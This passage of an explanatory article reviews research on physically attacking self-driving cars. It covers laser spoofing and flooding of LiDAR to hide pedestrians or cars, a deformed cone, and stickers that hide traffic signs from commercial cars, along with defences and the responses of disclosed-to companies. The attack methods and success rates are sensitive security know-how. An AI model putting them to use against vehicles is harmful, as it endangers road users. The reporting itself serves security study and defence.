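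Random timing prevents attackers from predicting when the LiDAR will fire, so the kind of scheduling that PLA-LiDAR depends on fails. The LiDAR still registers false pulses, but at the wrong distances. On the least random sensor in the study, the errors had a standard deviation of 1.5 metres, enough to spread a false car's points beyond the car's outline. Sato and colleagues modelled this for a false car at 15 distances up to 14 metres. The attack fooled five detectors in 80% to 100% of trials without random timing, but the averages fell to between 16% and 34% with it.

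The detector's training data mattered at least as much. PointPillars, trained on the nuScenes dataset, accepted the false car every time, however random the timing. That version could also recognise a car from as few as ten points, which made hiding a real car from it unusually hard. Apollo's version rejected most of the scattered fakes but was easier to hide real cars from, so a company can't solve both problems simply by retraining the detector.

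Fingerprinting, by contrast, was much better at stopping attacks that hide a real car than attacks that create a false one. The Hesai XT32 sends pulses in pairs and appears to check the gap between them, but about 100 false points still got through by chance. That can be enough to suggest a car, and in the model fingerprinting reduced the success of creating attacks by only 3% on average. Hiding a car is harder because the attacker has to displace nearly all its points.

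### Hiding objects without prediction

An attacker who can't predict a LiDAR's random timing can still flood the sensor with pulses. Sato and colleagues fired pulses more often than the LiDAR took measurements, so nearly every measurement caught one at an arbitrary moment. The points on a real object then scatter to random distances and its shape disappears. The attack can hide a real pedestrian but can't create a convincing fake one. In a test with stationary equipment, it hid five real cars from Apollo's detector in all 100 frames, over more than ten seconds.

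The team also simulated complete drives in which Apollo approached a stopped car at 40 km/h. When the attack began at least 18 metres away, Apollo hit the car in all ten drives at each distance tested, for both older Velodynes and for a newer sensor with random timing. It never hit the car with the XT32. When the attack began only 10 metres away, Apollo had already detected the car, so it almost never hit it.

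These results cover only sensors that anyone can buy, as the team couldn't obtain the LiDARs that Waymo builds for its own robotaxis. An Ouster sensor registered only 28 false points, but this is weak evidence that it resists attack, mainly because it uses an unusual wavelength for which the researchers had no suitable laser.

### Hitting a moving target

Sato and colleagues had tested their laser on stationary sensors at up to 10 metres. A follow-up by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), dealt with aiming the lasers. An earlier method had looked for the LiDAR in ordinary camera images and failed at 10 metres in the team's tests. The new system uses an infrared camera to find the light the LiDAR emits, and a motor keeps the attack lasers pointed at the sensor. It could follow a car from 110 metres away.

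On a private road, a person drove a car with a newer Livox LiDAR towards a pedestrian standing 2 metres from the lane. The researchers made four runs at each of six speeds. At 60 km/h, the flooding attack hid the pedestrian in at least 96% of frames in every distance band from 70 metres down to 20. The car covers that distance in three seconds, and 20 metres is the braking distance at that speed, not counting reaction time. Higher speeds didn't make the attack less effective. The tests show that a laser can stay on a fast car for long enough to matter, at least on a straight, flat road.

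In the 60 km/h test, where the laser hid a person from the car's LiDAR, the car was not driving itself. For an end-to-end test, the team used a small development vehicle run by Autoware.AI, with an older Velodyne LiDAR. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres before an inflatable car the size of an SUV. When the laser hid the inflatable car, the vehicle drove into it at 5 km/h. In another test, at 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped for a false wall and stayed there while the attack lasted. The test road didn't allow a faster run under computer control, so none of these tests attacked a self-driving vehicle at high speed.

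The low-speed car also depended on a simple LiDAR detector that groups neighbouring points into clusters. The crash is good evidence that a driving system will act on missing LiDAR data, but it doesn't show much about how a car would respond if its cameras detected the inflatable SUV.

The follow-up also weakens the case for fingerprinting. If false pulses arrive fast enough, one will match the required gap, but a laser running that fast overheats and loses power. The team avoided this by firing at the highest rate only while the LiDAR was scanning the object they wanted to hide. In a stationary outdoor test, they hid a real car from the XT32 with 98% success over 15 seconds, although the same model had prevented every collision in the earlier simulation.

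The improved attack gave weaker results on the road. Against a different fingerprinting LiDAR at 60 km/h, it hid the pedestrian in every frame beyond 40 metres, but in only 50% of frames between 20 and 30 metres. Without the attack, the detector found the pedestrian in 49% of frames at that distance, so the laser made no visible difference there. Sato and colleagues attribute the weaker close-range results mainly to their receiver, which sometimes missed the LiDAR's pulses and so failed to trigger the attack. They expect better equipment to fix this.

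### Defences inside the sensor

Sato and colleagues recommend random timing for every new LiDAR, with as much variation as possible. It does not reduce range, poses no risk to eyes and stops an attacker from creating precise fake objects. It is much less effective against flooding, as the simulated collisions showed.

A more complex fingerprint would help with that but would shorten the LiDAR's range. Eye-safety rules limit the laser's total power, so a LiDAR that sends *N* pulses for each measurement can give each one only 1/*N* of the power. Its range then falls to roughly 1/√*N* of what a single pulse would reach, so using four pulses would halve it. Wavelengths that the eye tolerates better could ease the limit.

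Detecting the attack may be easier than preventing it, because flooding leaves a patch of randomly scattered points that real scenes rarely produce and software could look for. *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025) covers detection as well as attacks. After detecting an attack, the car still needs a way to handle the area it can't sense. Slowing down would make a collision less likely, but it would also let anyone with a suitable laser hold up traffic.

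## What companies replied and what tests on commercial systems found

According to their project page, Cao and colleagues warned 31 companies developing or testing self-driving vehicles before the symposium that the deformed cone might put their cars at risk. By 18 May 2021, 19 had replied. Most were still investigating whether the attack affected them and how badly, and some had met the researchers. UC Irvine's *New Security Threat for Self-Driving Cars* (2021), a news article from the university of two of the researchers, says all 19 were investigating. The project page is the better guide because it is more cautious and was written by the team that contacted the companies.

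Neither account names a company that replied or gives the result of any investigation. The article quotes Waymo about a separate incident ten days earlier, when traffic cones confused one of its taxis, which stopped and waited for help.

Some of the paper's authors worked in the industry. Jin Fang was at Baidu Research, part of the company that makes Apollo, the study's main target. Others worked at NVIDIA and at Inceptio, which develops self-driving trucks. Baidu almost certainly knew about the attack, but Fang's co-authorship doesn't show whether the company changed its software.

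Alfred Chen, another co-author, later wrote in his slides *On the Cyber-Physical Security of Connected and Autonomous Driving Systems* that disclosure led more than 30 companies to start investigations. This larger number apparently counts all of the group's attacks together. Chen also reports there that the group disclosed four flaws in the way connected cars exchange security certificates. The IEEE working group in charge of the standard acknowledged all four and planned to include fixes in the next version.

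Unlike most protocol flaws, the cone attack has no definite fix, because it exploits a general weakness of neural networks that Cao and colleagues call far from solved. A company could therefore take the attack seriously and still have no fix to announce.

There is just as little public information about the sound and laser attacks. Northeastern University's *There are ghosts in your machine*, an article about Poltergeist co-author Kevin Fu, includes no company's response. In it, Fu says an attack might make a car drive into an object it can't detect, but that this "depends on a lot more, like the software stack." On lasers, IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Tech Vulnerable to Attack, Study Finds* reports that newer LiDARs have features that deter false objects, but this doesn't show that manufacturers were responding to PLA-LiDAR.

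A company's silence isn't evidence that its system is safe or unsafe, since the company might have found no weakness or found one it couldn't fix.

### Rocks and emergency brakes

Throwing a rock in front of a car could also make it crash. Cao and colleagues reply that rocks and nails endanger human drivers too, so they don't reveal a fault in self-driving technology. The software's failure to detect a printed object that people can see is a fault that engineers could work on.

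This is a good reason to study the attack, but it doesn't show that the attack makes roads more dangerous. A vandal who just wants to cause a crash would find a rock much easier to use than a printed object, which has to be designed against software the vandal must first obtain. The printed object would appeal mainly to someone who wants self-driving cars to crash while human drivers steer around it, or who wants one design to work on every car with the same software. The objection that a rock would be easier is therefore strong against claims about everyday risk, but it does little to refute the claim that the software has a defect.

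Emergency braking is a more serious objection, since it might stop the car even after the main software has missed the cone. Cao and colleagues answer that it is only a backup and often fails. They cite a 60% failure rate reported in 2019 by AAA, the American motoring organisation, for popular models such as the Toyota Camry and Tesla Model 3. That figure is too old to be good evidence about cars sold in 2026. AAA also wasn't testing attacks, so its results don't show whether emergency braking would stop for the deformed cone, which depends on whether the braking system's own sensors detect it.

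Chen's slides contain more direct evidence, from a different attack by the same group. A patch made to look like dirt on the road misled a lane-centring system, and a real vehicle with emergency braking crashed in all ten runs. That attack misdirects the steering rather than hiding an obstacle, but it shows that, as Cao and colleagues say, emergency braking can't always prevent a crash when a car's perception is wrong. Still, a brake that worked half the time would cut the crash rate well below the 100% they found in simulation.

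Cao and colleagues accept that nobody outside Waymo or its competitors knows whether those companies' cars are vulnerable, because the software isn't public. But they argue that any company that fuses the results of camera and LiDAR neural networks is susceptible "at least at the design level."

Some shape probably exists that would fool Waymo's networks, but an attacker without access to them would have to use a shape designed against other networks. It takes testing to learn how often such attacks transfer, and some of the same researchers later tested this on cars that anyone can buy.

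### Replaying sign attacks on four cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested the camera function that shows drivers the speed limit or warns them of a stop sign. At least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States offer it. Earlier studies tested one car at a time. For instance, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed signs consistently fooled a commercial system in real driving.

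The team borrowed or rented four of these five cars: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, all from the 2023 or 2024 model year. Because of an agreement with the manufacturers, the paper doesn't identify the four or match results to models. One car recognised only stop signs, two only speed limits and one both, which gave the team five functions to attack.

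Wang and colleagues tested three attacks that use printed stickers to hide a sign they are placed on. RP2 (2018) came from Kevin Eykholt's team, known for its stop-sign stickers. The other two came from *Seeing isn't Believing* (2019), or SIB, and *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), or FTE. All three had already worked in the physical world on models they weren't designed against. None of the original teams had released code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with their advice. Under the original conditions, the rebuilt RP2 and FTE did about as well as the originals, and the rebuilt SIB did better.

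The attacks were black-box. The team designed the stickers against two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, then drove each car towards the altered signs. They tested all 30 combinations of three attacks, two detectors and five functions, with three trials each. Each trial was a whole drive past a sign, and the attack succeeded only if the car failed to display the sign when the driver would need it.

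| Attack | Success on unfamiliar systems, original paper | Successful drives on the four cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 3 of 30 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 3 of 30 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 30 |

Without stickers, the cars displayed the sign on every drive. With stickers, two of the 30 combinations succeeded every time and the other 28 never did. Both successes were with stop signs on the same car, the one that recognised both kinds of sign. Neither attack could hide a speed limit sign from that car. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. FTE never worked in these tests, although it had the best published record, including a success against an unnamed commercial car.

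Published transfer rates therefore predicted the attacks' success on these cars poorly, and were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. RP2 had the lowest published rate but hid the stop sign from one car in all three drives. An attack that works half the time would fail in all three drives about one time in eight, so zero successes for one combination is weak evidence. Twenty-eight such zeros, however, make it very unlikely that the attacks generally work half the time.

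Wang and colleagues say that their results cover at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This overstates their coverage, because the figure counts every car that five brands sold, while the team tested one model from each of four brands. They tested only in sunshine, on the roof of a car park, at 5 mph (8 km/h). They recorded what the car displayed to its driver, so a successful attack meant that a symbol was missing from the dashboard, not that the car ran a stop sign.

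The team told all four manufacturers, including the maker of the vulnerable car. The paper doesn't report a fix.

### Why a remembered sign is hard to hide

While investigating the low success rate, the team found that most of the cars stored the signs they detected. The researchers showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars responded on every run as if the sign were still there. Object tracking typically keeps an object it no longer detects for at most three seconds, but these cars kept the sign until they had passed its location.

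Storing signs makes hiding attacks harder and creating attacks easier. Suppose a car has *m* chances to recognise and store a sign as it approaches, and an attack works at each chance with probability *f*. A hiding attack must work every time, which has probability *f*<sup>*m*</sup>. The probability that a creating attack succeeds is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*m*</sup>, because it only has to work once. If *f* is one half and *m* is 5, hiding works 3% of the time and creating works 97% of the time.

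Allowing for memory greatly lowers an attack's estimated success rate when the attack works poorly at some distances. In one outdoor test where the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, RP2 hid a stop sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. Its average across all distances was 57%, but the estimate fell below 7% once the team allowed for memory. The estimate for SIB, which had no such weak range, fell from 87% to 45%.

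These estimates probably exaggerate the effect, because multiplying the probabilities treats each chance as independent, and an attack that works at 20 metres will usually also work at 19. Driving slowly in the car park also gave the cars more chances to recognise the sign. The number of chances is roughly *d*/(*vt*), where *d* is the distance at which the car can first recognise the sign, *v* is its speed and *t* is the time it needs to store the sign. A car covers 50 metres in 22 seconds at 5 mph but in less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so a hiding attack might work better on an ordinary street.

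Memory may not be the main reason the attacks failed. The one car that didn't remember signs resisted all six combinations the team tried on it, while the only car the attacks fooled did remember them. Wang and colleagues suggest memory only as one possible major factor. Four cars are too few to separate the effect of memory from the effect of differences between the detectors.

The same memory should make false signs more dangerous, because the car would retain a sign it detected only briefly. Wang and colleagues estimated that SIB's creating attack would succeed 64% of the time on unfamiliar public models, compared with 12% for its hiding attack. They tested no creating attacks on the four cars.

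None of these results applies directly to the deformed cone. In the 2021 simulation, both networks missed the cone in every frame, so the car had no detection to store. Memory would help only if a real car detected the cone at least briefly. Most brands also seem to recognize signs with cameras alone, whereas the cone has to avoid detection by LiDAR as well.

### How often researchers test the whole car

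Researchers have tested few attacks against sensor fusion. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 121 papers on self-driving cars, ground robots and drones. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, only 4 had been tested against a system that used fusion. In the 2026 survey by Khan and colleagues, 7 of 48 studies attacked fusion and 15 included real-world tests. Sixteen papers proposed fusion as a defence but gave no evidence that it would stop the attack in question.

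Chen's slides cite the group's 2022 review of 53 papers, about a quarter of which tested the whole driving system. That share is now several years old, and whole-system tests can be run in simulation rather than on a real car, as with the cone crashes.

These gaps matter because an error in one component may never affect the car's braking. In an example from Zhang, Luo and colleagues, researchers had fooled a neural network that predicts where other vehicles will go, but Apollo uses that network only when a vehicle is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Another attack placed objects around a parked car to make a self-driving car predict that the parked car was about to move, but Apollo doesn't make predictions for parked cars.

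The rest of the system can also make a small error worse. Using recorded driving data, Zhang, Luo and colleagues switched a nearby car's label between "car" and "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker discarded its history of the car, and the software stopped predicting the car's path. In another experiment, they delayed the LiDAR data by one second, and the fusion network BEVFusion missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead. The team altered the data directly, so the experiments don't show that an attacker could cause these errors on a road. But they suggest that whole-system tests may not always be reassuring.

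Khan and colleagues attribute the shortage of real tests mostly to cost and access. Each test needs a closed track, a safety driver and an expensive instrumented car, and outsiders rarely see how a commercial system combines its sensors. The companies have all of this, so they could run the tests that academics can't.

### What crash statistics leave out

Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, and Waymo reports far fewer injury crashes for its cars than for human drivers. This is good evidence of the cars' safety in ordinary driving, including around odd objects that turn up on city streets by accident.

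The overall crash rate does not measure resistance to attack. If a share *p* of drives involves an attack, and the crash rate is *a* on those drives and *r* on the rest, the overall rate is (1 − *p*)*r* + *pa*. When *p* is close to zero, the overall rate is close to *r* even if every attack causes a crash. An attacker can also deliberately cause a failure that rarely happens by chance. As Fu told Northeastern University, "the adversary makes that one in a billion happen 100% of the time." Random dents rarely hid the 2021 cone, for example, so millions of miles driven among battered cones would reveal little about one shaped deliberately.

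Waymo's low injury rate makes it unlikely that attacks have often injured people so far.

It is harder to establish whether an attack has caused any particular crash. Khan and colleagues cite 617 autonomous vehicle crashes reported to US regulators between July 2021 and May 2024, but do not link any of them to an attack. An investigator might find a deformed cone at the scene, but a laser or an ultrasonic tone would leave traces only in the car's recordings, if anywhere. Without those recordings, a successful attack could look like an ordinary perception failure.
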